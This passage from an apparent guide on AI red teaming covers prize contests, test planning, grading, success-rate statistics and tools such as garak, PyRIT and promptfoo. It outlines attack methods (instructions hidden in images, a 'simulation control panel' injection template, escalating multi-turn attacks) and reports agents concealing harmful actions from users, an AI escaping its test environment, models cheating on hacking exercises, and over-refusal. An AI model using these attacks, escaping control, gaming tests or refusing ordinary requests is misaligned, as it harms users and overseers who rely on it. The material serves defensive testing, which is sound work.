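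Every model failed at least once on every kind of behaviour tested. Indirect prompt injection worked 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. The organisers selected 4,700 of the successful attacks as a benchmark. Most agents broke the rules in nearly all scenarios within 10 to 100 of these attacks. The working attacks were probably more useful to the sponsors than the ranking, because the sponsors can use them on the next model.

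The rules show who was likely to make money. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* divides the $171,800 as follows:

| Prize | Total | Who earned it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboards for most breaks | $86,000 | The top 40 to 100 people, depending on the wave |
| Shares for every break | $45,000 | Everyone with a break, in proportion |
| First to break a model on all of a wave's targets | $25,800 | One person per model and wave, at $300 each |
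| Harmless requests that a model wrongly refused | $10,000 | The top 20 people, at $500 each |
| First-ever break | $5,000 | The first 50 newcomers, at $100 each |

Each participant could get credit for only one break per model and target, so rewording a successful attack earned nothing more. Gray Swan gave an example in which each break was worth $5 from the shared pool. Winnings under $100 carried over to later contests, so someone earning only those shares would have needed 20 breaks to be paid. The average prize per participant was about $86, or roughly $4.30 an hour for someone who put in 20 hours. Most people would do better to treat the contest as practice, or as a way to get the fast-tracked job interviews that Gray Swan and the AI Security Institute offered the top ten.

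A smaller contest in late 2025 focused on indirect prompt injection and made success harder. An attack counted only if the agent did something harmful and, in nearly every scenario, gave the user no hint of this in its final answer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people shared a $40,000 prize fund and succeeded 8,648 times in about 272,000 attempts. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Real attacks would probably succeed less often, because criminals seldom see the agent's whole conversation beforehand or know exactly which action to aim for, as the contestants did.

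Each developer received the attacks on its own models and on open models, while the British and American institutes received all of the attacks. A buyer who sponsors a contest should ask early who will receive the attacks on its product, because they may be useful to competitors and criminals.

### The 2026 relaunch

On 20 October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with its largest contest so far, IPI (indirect prompt injection) Black. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, with new scenarios every week until 2 November. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) calls the contest the "most realistic AI red-teaming challenge to date". As a sponsor, Reflection has an interest in promoting the contest, but its claim has some support because the targets included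 the software that real products wrap around a model, while participants in earlier rounds attacked simulations.

The public Arena offers only models with their safeguards on. Gray Swan also runs private arenas for frontier laboratories, where vetted people who have signed nondisclosure agreements sometimes attack models without safeguards. A public contest to get weapons advice from an unprotected model would be reckless, but keeping this work private means that outsiders never see some of the most serious results. It also means that a freelancer may have nothing to show the next client for their best work, though they can ask for a reference or for permission to name the client and the type of work.

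Supervision has also become stricter. In 2025 Gray Swan banned automated tools and required participants to write every attack by hand. Under the new rules, a person must stay in charge of each agent in a test, and Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores an agent that does things it shouldn't. The company says it also tests whether agents can escape its simulated environments and monitors them during contests.

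Other contests have narrower aims. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) describes a contest held from December 2024 to February 2025, in which researchers attacked specific defences against indirect prompt injection. This is a good use of prize money, because an inventor's own attacks are hardly a test of a defence. The security vendor CrowdStrike ran *Agents of Chaos*, a $100,000 game, in September 2026. It introduces players to attacks on agents and promotes a product that detects such attacks.

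### Whether testers are getting scarcer

Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to red-team frontier models. When the Arena opened, most targets were chatbots, and clever participants could usually jailbreak even the best-defended ones within about a day. Its leading red teamer was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at persuading models to break their rules. Attacking an agent takes more technical skill than persuading a chatbot, because it may involve setting up a test environment and hiding text on a web page.

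The community has about 15,000 members, based on participation in its Discord chat channel. Fredrikson said the number hadn't fallen but would have without a lot of work by Gray Swan. But a Discord count is weak evidence of how many people still compete, and he has a business reason to describe his community as hard to replace.

Contest turnout fell from almost 2,000 in spring 2025 to 464 in the later contest, which seems to support him. But the prize fund also fell, from $171,800 to $40,000, and prizes came to about $86 per participant in both contests, so turnout may simply have depended on the prize money. Two contests are too few to tell, and the second was also shorter and harder.

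There is better evidence that a few people do much of the successful work. Dziemian and colleagues looked for attack templates that worked in several scenarios with only small changes. They found five groups, four of which each came from a single person. One person's template, which told the model that it was in a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A buyer may therefore learn more from contracting one such person than from adding a few hundred contestants, but usually needs a contest to find that person.

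Fredrikson also thinks that an undergraduate with no technical background could become competent without years of experience. The new Arena has beginners' challenges, training certificates and a route to paid client work. Gray Swan promised "high-paying security engagements" to people who built a record in *Proving Ground*, its weekly practice arena from 2025. Gray Swan benefits from having many hopefuls practise for little money, so it makes sense for a beginner to ask how many participants it has hired for such work and at what rate.

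### Hourly work through vendors

Data-work vendors recruit differently. For example, Diversify Tech's *AI Red Teamer @ July AI* is an advert for writers and storytellers. The Melbourne lawyer's success suggests that such recruits can do well against a chatbot, though testing an agent's tools still requires a penetration tester.

Other vendors sell professional knowledge. PowerToFly's *AI red teaming* describes a financial company whose risk model passed every security test before a Portuguese-speaking analyst noticed that its Portuguese warnings understated the risk. PowerToFly doesn't name the company and ends by offering to assemble a team of such experts. But the argument for using them holds up without this story, because one of Alvarado Garcia's interviewees found a similar problem in the English and Chinese answers about eyesight.

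A fair hourly rate is hard to establish from adverts. The salary range at 10a Labs for similar writing work comes to about $35 to $45 an hour over a 2,000-hour year. A freelancer needs more than that to be as well off, because they have to cover holidays, insurance and gaps between projects. The client pays still more because the vendor adds a margin. Unpaid time also lowers what a freelancer earns per hour. Someone who spends ten unpaid hours on qualifying tests and instructions, then works 40 hours at $45 an hour, makes $36 for each hour spent.

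Vendors often engage these workers as independent contractors, who generally get no sick pay or guaranteed hours. The workers may legally count as employees, however, if the vendor fixes their hours, monitors their screens and forbids other work. The rules differ between countries and between American states. A client that gives the workers daily orders may share the vendor's liability for misclassifying them, so it should check how the vendor engages people before signing a contract.

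Disputes are also likely over rejected work, such as when a tester spends an hour on an attack that the reviewer calls a duplicate or out of scope. The contract should specify who judges the work, how soon, and whether testers are paid for good-faith attempts that fail. Gray Swan's practice of having humans review appeals is worth copying. The contract should also cover support for people who have to read disturbing output.

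Paying by the hour at least lets a tester report honestly that nothing worked, and removes the incentive to reword one trick 40 times.

### What a distinct finding costs

Suppose the bank wants outsiders to attack its chatbot and can pay experts by the hour, offer a bounty or run a prize contest. It counts two reports as one finding if the same fix stops both. The figures below are assumptions, except the $100 an hour for staff time, which is roughly equivalent to a salary of $190,000.

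| | Hourly experts | Bounty | Prize contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments to testers | $20,000 (200 hours at $100) | $10,000 ($1,000 per distinct finding) | $30,000 |
| Staff time checking reports | $4,000 (40 reports, an hour each) | $15,000 (150 reports, an hour each) | $10,000 (100 hours, after automated judging) |
| Building a public test copy | None | None | $10,000 |
| **Total cost** | **$24,000** | **$25,000** | **$50,000** |
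| Valid reports | 30 | 40 | 500 |
| Distinct valid findings | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| **Cost per distinct finding** | **$1,200** | **$2,500** | **$2,500** |

The experts cost the least per finding, and most of the assumptions can change a good deal without affecting that. If their rate doubles, each finding costs $2,200. If staff can check a bounty report in half an hour, the bounty's cost per finding falls to $1,750, and halving the contest's prize money has the same effect on the contest.

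The result depends on the number of distinct findings. If the contest's 500 valid reports contain 42 separate faults instead of 20, the contest becomes slightly cheaper per fault than the experts. If the experts keep finding the same thing and report only eight faults, each fault costs $3,000 and the experts become the worst choice. If the bank counts every differently worded attack as a finding, the contest costs $100 per finding, but it looks cheap only because of how the bank counts.

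In the real contests, the cost per result depends just as much on what counts as a result. The spring 2025 prize fund comes to less than $3 per successful attack, about $177 for each pairing of a model with a scenario, and about $3,900 per scenario. These figures exclude the cost of building the scenarios and judging the entries. Before counting attacks, Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact copies aimed at the same model and scenario, so the simulation template alone accounts for 63 attacks in their benchmark.

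Findings may also be hard to reproduce. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed. Even attacks on the more robust models worked again only about half the time or somewhat more. If half of the bank's contest findings can't be reproduced, the cost of each useful finding doubles to $5,000.

Contests still make sense for the laboratories because they split the cost. The $171,800 comes to about $7,800 for each of the 22 models, and the attacks can be reused. The bank has one chatbot and no partners, so it should hire the experts. Before they start, it should write its definition of a distinct finding into the contract. Nobody knows which reports share a cause until someone fixes one, so after each fix the bank should rerun the attacks in every open report and merge the reports whose attacks stopped working.

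## Planning, carrying out and judging a red-team test

Suppose the bank gives its outside experts 25 days to attack the customer chatbot. Before testing starts, the bank and the testers must agree on what the test is for, what the testers may touch and what counts as a failure. The testers then explore, repeat the attacks that seem to work, and rate and report them, and someone checks the repairs. Vagueness in the initial agreement causes trouble at every later stage, because the testers can't measure how often the chatbot breaks a rule unless the rule is written down.

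The most useful public account of the procedure is still the paper by Bullwinkel and colleagues on Microsoft's tests of 100 generative AI products. It covers 80 operations since 2021, according to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*. Apps and features made up 45% of the targets, models 24%, plugins 16% and copilots (Microsoft's name for its AI assistants) 15%. About three-quarters of the targets were systems built around a model, like the bank's. The testers were writing about their own work, so the paper is a better guide to method than to results.

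### Purpose and threat model

A test can look for unknown faults or measure how often a known fault occurs. Exploration needs varied testers with the freedom to choose what they try, while measurement needs fixed prompts and many repeats. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) criticise much of the field's counting but accept that a surprising failure can be worth finding even if its rate is unknown. A bank that has never tested its chatbot should spend most of its testing time exploring, then measure the few faults that matter.

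Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting from the harm and working backwards to the attacks that could cause it. The same model poses different risks when helping someone write fiction than when summarising patients' records, so a list of popular jailbreaks is a poor place to begin. Microsoft's team breaks each case into five parts, which the table applies to two of the team's tests and to the bank.

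| | Model that reads images | Automated scam | The bank's chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | A model that takes a picture and a question | A language model connected to speech software | The chatbot, its balance lookup and the login |
| Actor | A user who wants illegal content | A scammer | A fraudster with an ordinary account |
| Technique | Putting the request inside the picture | Assuring the model that nobody will come to harm | For the testers to find |
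| Weakness | Safety training that works less well on images | Safeguards that give way to reassurance | For the testers to find |
| Impact | Help with a crime | Someone falls for the scam | The fraudster sees another customer's balance |

A model that reads images usually refused when testers typed their requests, but often complied when the instructions were in an image. A team that tested only typed prompts would have called it safe.

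Microsoft testers built a scam system by giving a language model a set of persuasion tactics and connecting it to software that turns speech into text and text into speech. The system could hold a spoken conversation with a victim. The test was meant to find out what the model made possible, so it was enough to show that someone could build such a system. Microsoft didn't measure how many people it would fool.

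The actor in a threat model doesn't have to be hostile. The bank should add a row for a customer in debt who asks for advice at midnight, because testers who see only fraudsters listed have no reason to try that conversation. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues noticed the same gap in their interviews, where participants tended to assess risk for a generic population and rarely asked who would be harmed.

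A purpose such as "find anything harmful" tends to fail because testers with little time look for easy successes, as the players at DEF CON did with the credit card number. The report then ends up with 30 findings of one kind.

### Rules, access and people

The rules should specify which systems and accounts the testers may use, what hours they may work, what they must do with any real customer data they find, and whom to call if something breaks. The bank also has to check its model supplier's terms, because losing access halfway through would end the test and might take down the bank's chatbot too. One practitioner in the interview study said that OpenAI had cut off his laboratory's access because its red-teaming work kept generating harmful text.

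Testers can work on the live chatbot or on a copy. A copy with invented customers is safer and lets them attack freely, but the results apply to the live chatbot only if both have the same filters, permissions and system prompt. The bank should freeze the version being tested until the test ends. If a developer rewrites the system prompt on day eight, nobody can tell whether an attack stopped working because of the change or by chance.

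Isolation matters more when the target is an agent. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) recounts how an AI model escaped its test environment in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident and broke into another company's live network.

Then the bank has to decide how much to show the testers. Testers who can read the system prompt and the code find faults faster, while testers who see only the chat window learn what a stranger could do. With 25 days, it makes sense to give them the code, because withholding it would mostly mean paying for a week of guesswork. The bank can then ask them to mark which attacks would have worked without it.

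Bullwinkel and colleagues think people are hardest to replace when judging an answer takes specialist knowledge, familiarity with a culture or a sense of how someone in distress would feel. The bank would therefore need a persuasive writer as well as the penetration tester, and a few hours from compliance staff who can recognise wrong answers about money.

The bank might allot two days to planning, ten to exploration, five to reproducing the findings and three to rating them and writing the report. It should keep the other five for the retest, because if the contract ends when the report arrives, nobody will be left to check the fixes.

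### Defining a violation

Many people who build collections of attack prompts adopt someone else's definition of harm. Ten of the 22 practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed reused existing collections, and usually adopted their categories. One practitioner chose mostly prompts about illegal acts, which he considered more serious than fake news about celebrities. Another, who was writing prompts about stigmas, kept the ones that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States. Both choices are defensible, but someone who later downloads the prompts may not realise that anyone made these choices.

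Few of the interviewees worked in industry, so the study is a better guide to published research than to commercial testing. Still, a testing firm may well use the same public collections of prompts, so the bank should ask where the firm gets its prompts.

Some collections of test prompts rely on a poor definition of harm. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a large comparison of jailbreaks, and found one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts on political activity, they judged that only one clearly called for something OpenAI's policy forbade, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. A model that answered all ten would look dangerous in the results, mostly because it answered prompts that didn't clearly call for anything forbidden.

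Other cases are genuinely hard to judge. Two interviewees weren't sure whether a chatbot that recites Ed Sheeran's lyrics infringes copyright. Another had moved abroad and found it hard to judge prompts about smoking cannabis because the law was different in their home country. An answer can also begin with a refusal and then supply what the user asked for.

Researchers seem drawn to these disputed harms. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* sorted 104 papers by the risks they studied. Of these, 69 covered risks that people disagree about, such as hate speech, while 19 covered risks that almost everyone would call a fault, such as leaking private data. The bank should start with the undisputed risks.

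A workable definition of a failure describes something a stranger could check, such as "The chatbot reveals any fact about an account that doesn't belong to the logged-in user." "The chatbot gives inappropriate financial advice" becomes workable only once compliance staff have written out what "inappropriate" means. Two people can then check the definition by separately grading the same 20 sample answers. If they disagree on six of them, the definition needs more work, and finding that out before the test saves a lot of work later.

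Testers can also choose categories before or after testing. One interviewee set 22 beforehand, while another collected real conversations and then sorted them into six types. Setting categories beforehand makes results easier to compare, but those categories won't cover harms that nobody expected. The bank can set a handful beforehand and include one called "other".

### Scoring the request and the response

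The topic of a request is a poor guide to harm when the request could be innocent or criminal. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale AI, which sells red-team testing to AI laboratories, businesses and public bodies, handles such requests. Its example is a port scanner, a program that finds open ports, the points where computers on a network accept connections. A security team can use it to find ports to close, and an attacker can use the same program to find a way in.

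Scale's graders give each conversation two scores. They first score the request from the prompt alone, before reading the answer, because a request looks more malicious when the answer is dangerous than when it is harmless. Then they score how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm, by asking what the user would still have to supply. For example, a user who gets an explanation of an attack still has to write the code and find a target, while one who gets working code only has to find a target.

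The two scores together set the severity: P0 (critical), P1 (high) or P2 (medium). A working scanner is a medium finding if the user wanted to check their own code, and a critical one if the user named a target. Graders ignore cover stories and judge the conversation as a whole, since an attacker can ask for a tool in harmless-looking pieces. Refusing a legitimate request also counts as a failure. To test for that, Scale writes four versions of a prompt on the same topic and checks that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises.

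This scheme is sensible, but a careful attacker won't name the victim. The model then provides the same scanner, and the finding's rating drops from critical to medium even though the code can do just as much damage. The scheme is better for judging whether a model responds properly to what it has been told than for estimating what a determined criminal could get from it.

In September 2026 Scale ran 1,849 human-written prompts against six models. The prompts covered eight kinds of attack and 20 ways of getting a model to cooperate. A language model graded the answers, counting an answer as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The worst performer, an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the weights so that anyone can run it), produced violations on 44% of the prompts. Every closed model from a frontier laboratory stayed below 16%, and the two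 best stayed below 1%.

A gap between 44% and 1% is too wide for grader error alone to explain, but smaller differences among the closed models are less reliable. Each prompt was also a single message, so the figures don't cover requests split across several messages or coding agents that write and run their own attacks, although Oathout and colleagues recommend testing for both. Scale benefits when developers worry about misuse, but its main practical conclusion is mild. It concludes that a frontier model protects nobody by refusing to explain port scanners to a developer, because an attacker can use a more permissive model.

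The bank's chatbot has a similar problem. Most people who ask how the bank checks identity over the phone have lost a password, but a few plan to impersonate someone, and both groups make the same request. The testers should therefore focus on whether the response contains enough information to get a caller past the check.

### Exploring

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple attacks often work, so testers should try them before elaborate ones. They might start with a question an ordinary customer would ask, then change one thing at a time, such as the language, the tone, the length of the conversation or where the instruction appears. Software can send the variations, but a person still has to notice the odd answer that suggests a new line of attack.

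Testers can reuse published prompts, write their own or collect conversations from real people. Reuse is quick and allows comparison with earlier work, but it brings in a lot of repetition. One interviewee said that BeaverTails, a popular collection, contained more than 100 harmful actions but that most of its sentences reworded the same few. Prompts written for the test fit the product better. Another interviewee first asked about the application's purpose, for example whether it was an insurer's assistant or a customer service agent, and then chose the data. He combined prompts from people, which he found subtler, with prompts from a model, which covered more topics.

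Test conversations need to run for several turns. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite a study in which some models were 71% more vulnerable after five turns in English. For example, a chatbot that at first refuses to discuss another customer's account may reveal more after a friendly exchange about a joint mortgage.

Testers should log every prompt and answer from the start, including failed attempts, along with the model version and settings. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their paper because the logs they had were not detailed enough to reanalyse. Poor logs usually leave out the failed attempts, which are needed to calculate a success rate.

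### Reproducing and counting

A finding starts as one conversation in which something went wrong. To turn it into evidence, a different tester repeats the conversation on a fresh copy of the system and counts how often the failure recurs.

According to Gray Swan's tracker, a single attempt has a 1.4% chance of getting past the chemical misuse safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and so a 98.6% chance of failing. If attempts are independent, the chance that all of 50 attempts fail is 0.986 to the power of 50, or about 49%, so an attacker who tries 50 times has about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once.

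Real attempts aren't independent, because some requests are much harder than others. Suppose that out of 100 requests, 90 never work and ten work 14% of the time. The average is still 1.4%, and someone who picks a request at random for each of 50 attempts still has about a 51% chance of at least one success. But someone who needs an answer to one particular request and repeats it 50 times has only about a 10% chance, because repetition helps only if the request is one of the ten.

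Skill matters too. According to Gray Swan's contest figures, 4,508 testers made 5.7 million attempts against 26 models, an average of more than 1,200 each, and 2.8% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had the same chance, almost anyone who made that many would have succeeded at least once, but only 1,179 people (26%) did. Many of the others probably gave up after a few messages, but some testers are surely better than others. Attackers also learn from each refusal, which improves their odds, while a company can reduce those odds by banning suspicious accounts.

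Even if every attempt in a test fails, the true success rate may still be above zero. Suppose testers make 300 attempts and all of them fail. If the true success rate were *p*, the chance of this would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is therefore about 1%. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same bound.

If a red team makes 300 attempts and all of them fail, its report should say that the attack's success rate is probably below 1%, not that the attack doesn't work. At a true rate of 1%, an attacker who made 300 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

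The bound also applies only to attempts like the ones the testers made. If they sent ten prompts 30 times each, they tested only ten ideas. In the worst case, each prompt either always works or never does, so the repeats add no information and as many as 26% of similar prompts could work.

Comparisons between jailbreaks are misleading when each method gets a different number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported 89% success for its own jailbreak and 31% for a rival. The new method got 392 answers to each request and submitted the most promising one for judging, while the rival got only one answer. With 392 tries, a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to judging one medical treatment by two-year survival and another by three-year survival.

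They also sent each harmful request to an older Llama 2 model 50 times, unaltered and with the randomness turned up, and this succeeded for 83% of requests. In another study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had scored 88% on the same model. The graders differed, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the more sophisticated method doesn't seem to have added much. A vendor that offers the bank a proprietary attack should be able to show that it works better than sending the same request 50 times.

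### Errors in grading

Most practitioners in the interview study let a language model do at least some of the grading, because there is too much for people to read. One had run a competition with more than two million interactions. Only eight of the 22 included human checks. One interviewee complained that automated graders can score the same prompt differently on different occasions. Another warned against relying on a grader that nobody has tested for the task.

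These errors can make systems with the same failure rate appear to differ. Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case in which two systems both fail 50% of the time and the grader judges 80% of each system's answers correctly. Because the grader makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, the measured failure rates are 60% for one and 46% for the other.

A grader's errors distort the measured failure rate more when failures are rare. If the chatbot's true failure rate is 1%, a grader that catches 90% of real violations and wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers will flag about 2.9% of all answers, and more than two-thirds of those will be harmless. The bank should have a person read every flagged answer and a random sample of the rest, then give the grader's error rates in the report.

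If an AI agent carries out the attacks, someone also has to check how it succeeded. In the bank's test, for example, an agent might find the planted customer data in a configuration file without breaking the chatbot. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models a set of hacking exercises and audited the logs. Under ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. Excluding those passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. Kouremetis works for Dreadnode, which sells AI security products, though his audit is a reason to trust automated results less.

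### The report, the repair and the retest

The red team should list its findings in the order the bank should fix them. That order depends on how bad the result is, who could cause it, how often it works and how many customers it could reach. An open balance lookup comes first, because anyone with an account can use it and it works every time. The false refund promise affects fewer people and costs less, but customers will trigger it without trying. The bank should fix both before dealing with a rude limerick.

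The report should also list what the testers tried without success, with the number of attempts, and the risks they never tested. Readers tend to assume that a system is safe against anything the report leaves out. If nobody tried prompts in Polish, for example, the testers should say so.

Majumdar and colleagues say the organisation should then track each fault, rank it, repair it, and check that the repair hasn't caused new problems. It doesn't have to fix every fault, but it should know which ones it has chosen to leave. Each fault therefore needs a named owner and a date, or the name of whoever accepted the risk.

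How to retest depends on the fault. The balance lookup is ordinary software, so once a developer adds the missing check, a few requests with the wrong account number will show whether it works. The chatbot makes the false refund promise only in some conversations, so the testers need to measure how often it happens. Suppose it occurred in 23 of 200 conversations, or 11.5%, before the repair. If the testers see no false promise in ten conversations after the repair, they have learned very little, because that would happen about 29% of the time without a repair. If they see none in 200, the upper bound on the rate is about 1.5%, and the bank can be confident that the repair helped.

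The retest should include attacks the developers haven't seen, because a filter that blocks only the exact wording in the report will pass a retest that reuses it. It should also include harmless requests, since a chatbot that avoids false promises about refunds by refusing to discuss them can't help customers with refund questions. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* cites research on models so cautious that they wouldn't help someone buy a can of Coke.

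One round of red-teaming is seldom enough. Microsoft alternated attacks and repairs over several rounds for its Phi-3 language models, a process Bullwinkel and colleagues call a break-fix cycle. The cycle is meant to make attacks take more effort than they are worth, and they don't expect it to produce an unbreakable system.

### Whether red teaming is for show

In 2024 Michael Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University argued in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that presenting red teaming as the answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without making them much safer. They examined six exercises, including tests of Bing Chat, GPT-4 and two versions of Claude. All six found problems, and none led the developer to withhold the model. Developers often gave few details of their fixes, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the developers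 had dealt with the risks. Only three exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour.

Feffer and colleagues thought that conflicting interests might keep an internal team from ever recommending that a release be blocked, while an external team might recommend it but lack the power to enforce it.

Their evidence is old, and six exercises that happened to make the news were never a representative sample. A clear exception to the pattern came in September 2026, when OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results in alignment tests. The complaint about repairs is less dated. Majumdar and colleagues repeated it in 2025, writing that without tracking and verified fixes, red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise", and DEF CON's organisers have made the same complaint in harsher terms.

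Majumdar and colleagues also think that testers concentrate too much on the model. They propose that a red team question the whole system at seven stages, from the first proposal to retirement, when it would ask, for instance, what happens to the stored conversations. This is good advice for a large developer, but no 25-day test could cover all seven stages, and they acknowledge that some cybersecurity methods may not transfer to AI. The bank could adopt the easiest part by inviting one tester to the meeting where staff propose the next chatbot.

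Feffer and colleagues criticise red teaming but also make the best case for it. They found that in all six cases it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They wanted it to continue, with clearer rules and alongside other kinds of evaluation. Microsoft's defence is that red teaming is only the first step, and that other teams then measure, manage and govern the risks it finds. That is a fair description of how the work should fit together, but customers can't judge the later steps unless Microsoft shows them the results.

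The criticism applies more to a company's claims than to the testing itself. If a test finds an open balance lookup and the company closes it, the test has done some good, whatever the press release says. Testing does no good if nobody reads the findings, even with a hundred testers.

### What an outsider should ask for

A customer, regulator or journalist usually sees one sentence, such as "we red-teamed the model extensively". Five questions get behind it.

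| Ask about | A useful answer | A worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The threat model, and the risks nobody tested | "We tested for safety and security" |
| Hours | Working days for each kind of tester | The number of testers, with no time given |
| Access | The exact version, which safeguards were on, and what the testers could see | The product's name |
| Failures found | Distinct faults, with attempts, successes and the definition of success | A single percentage, or no failures at all |
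| Repairs confirmed | What the developer fixed, who retested it and what remains open | "We have addressed the findings" |

Red-team tests vary widely in length. In the cases Feffer and colleagues studied, crowdworkers and conference visitors spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two developers reported six or seven months of testing before release. A long test isn't necessarily a good one, but an afternoon is too short to explore a complex product.

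Outsiders judging a test's scope and access have some examples to copy. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, recorded whether developers ran their final tests on the version they released. Anthropic had done so for Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to the same entry, Anthropic concentrated on biological risks and ran no evaluations for chemical ones. A reader who saw only the biological results might have assumed that someone had tested for chemical risks too.

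A report that lists no failures should prompt more questions than one that lists several. The testers may have had too little time, too little access or a definition of failure that excluded the problems they found. Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute got all 22 models to fail in their 2025 contest, so a test that finds no failures in a new product has probably missed some.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) lists several benefits of using outside assessors, including confirming a developer's claims, adding an independent method and filling gaps in expertise. The forum is an industry body whose members decide when such assessments are appropriate, and the developer often pays for them. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers laboratories findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card". An assessor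 that sells such findings has reasons to be accurate but also to keep the client happy. A useful question is whether the assessor could publish a bad result without the client's consent.

The bank can ask the company that supplies its model the same questions. The supplier may have good reason to withhold the text of a working attack or the details of an unfixed fault, but it has much less reason to withhold how many days its testers worked, which risks they left out, or how many of the faults are still open.

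## Dividing the work between automated tools and people

When a tester needs to run the same refund conversation 200 times, software can send the prompts, record the answers and grade them. Some tools now generate the attacks as well. An employer that automates this much of a test still needs people who can tell whether the results are right.

### How an automated tool works

Most automated red-teaming tools have five parts: a source of attacks, a connection to the target, a grader, a loop that revises failed attempts, and a log. The attacks may come from a fixed list, templates, or a second language model instructed to attack the target.

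Suppose the bank uses such a tool to find out whether its chatbot will promise refunds the bank doesn't offer. The attacking model first writes as a customer who disputes a fee. The chatbot refuses, and the grader gives that answer 2 out of 10. The attacking model receives the answer and the score, then writes as an angry customer and as one who mentions a promise from a branch employee. The chatbot gives the second customer a vague half-promise, which scores 6, so the tool drops the angry customer and writes more versions of the message about the branch employee. The tool logs every attempt and stops when the chatbot promises a refund or the spending limit runs out.

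*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes several published versions of this loop. Tree of Attacks with Pruning follows several lines of attack at once and abandons the weak ones. Crescendo starts with an innocent question and escalates over many turns.

A simpler tool leaves out the loop and sends the same list every time. This is cheaper and makes two versions of a chatbot easy to compare, but it finds only faults that somebody has already thought of.

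### PyRIT, garak and promptfoo

NVIDIA's garak is a scanner that runs more than 190 probes on a model, each testing for one kind of weakness, such as leaking training data or obeying encoded instructions. According to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, detectors then check the answers, and garak prints a failure rate for each probe. By default it collects five answers to each prompt, which is too few to catch most rare faults.

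Rubinlake, a consultancy, warns that garak's scores can't be compared across probes and drift as the probes get harder. Most detectors use keywords or classifiers, so a person has to sort the hits. Rubinlake also points out that garak concentrates on the model or its endpoint, so it would probably miss an open balance lookup.

Microsoft's PyRIT is for people who want to build their own attacks. Microsoft (2024) launched it as an automation framework for security professionals and machine learning engineers. The *PyRIT* page now also lists a command-line scanner and a graphical interface, and the toolkit can attack a finished product through the product's web page. Dheekonda and colleagues object that users still have to know which attacks suit a target and how to combine them. They work for Dreadnode, which has a competing product, but their objection is fair and applies to any toolkit.

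Promptfoo is for developers, who describe their tests in a configuration file and can run them automatically whenever the code changes. OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it was buying the company behind it and would keep developing the open-source version. According to its project page, promptfoo is now part of OpenAI. In its *Red teaming* guide, OpenAI recommends promptfoo to people who want an open-source tool and offers enterprises a managed service.

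| | garak | PyRIT | promptfoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainer | NVIDIA | Microsoft's AI Red Team | OpenAI |
| Best use | Scanning a model for many known weaknesses | Building attacks for a particular target | Rerunning tests during development |
| Main skill needed | Using a command line | Python, for custom attacks | Writing configuration files |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | MIT | MIT |
| Latest version found | 0.18.0 | 1.2.1 | 0.125.1 |

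PyRIT, garak and promptfoo are all still in active development. Agent Security Index's *Best AI Red Teaming Tools in 2026* (2026) listed older versions of garak and PyRIT on 9 November, so both have had a release since. It dates promptfoo's latest release to 25 October and lists a limit of 10,000 probes a month for the free edition.

OpenAI now owns a popular tool for testing its own and its competitors' models. Anyone can inspect the code for favouritism, but a company choosing between OpenAI and another supplier would do well to repeat the important tests with a second tool.

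Counterfit, which Microsoft released in 2021, did a similar job for older kinds of models. It collected evasion attacks on systems that classify images, audio, text or tabular data, so a specialist could run them from one place. It is mostly of historical interest to someone testing a chatbot, but a company with a fraud detector still needs tests of that kind.

The bank's AI security engineer could keep the saved attacks in promptfoo and run a garak scan before each release. PyRIT makes more sense for the outside testers, who need new attacks for this particular chatbot and already know how to write them.

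### People and machines in 2025

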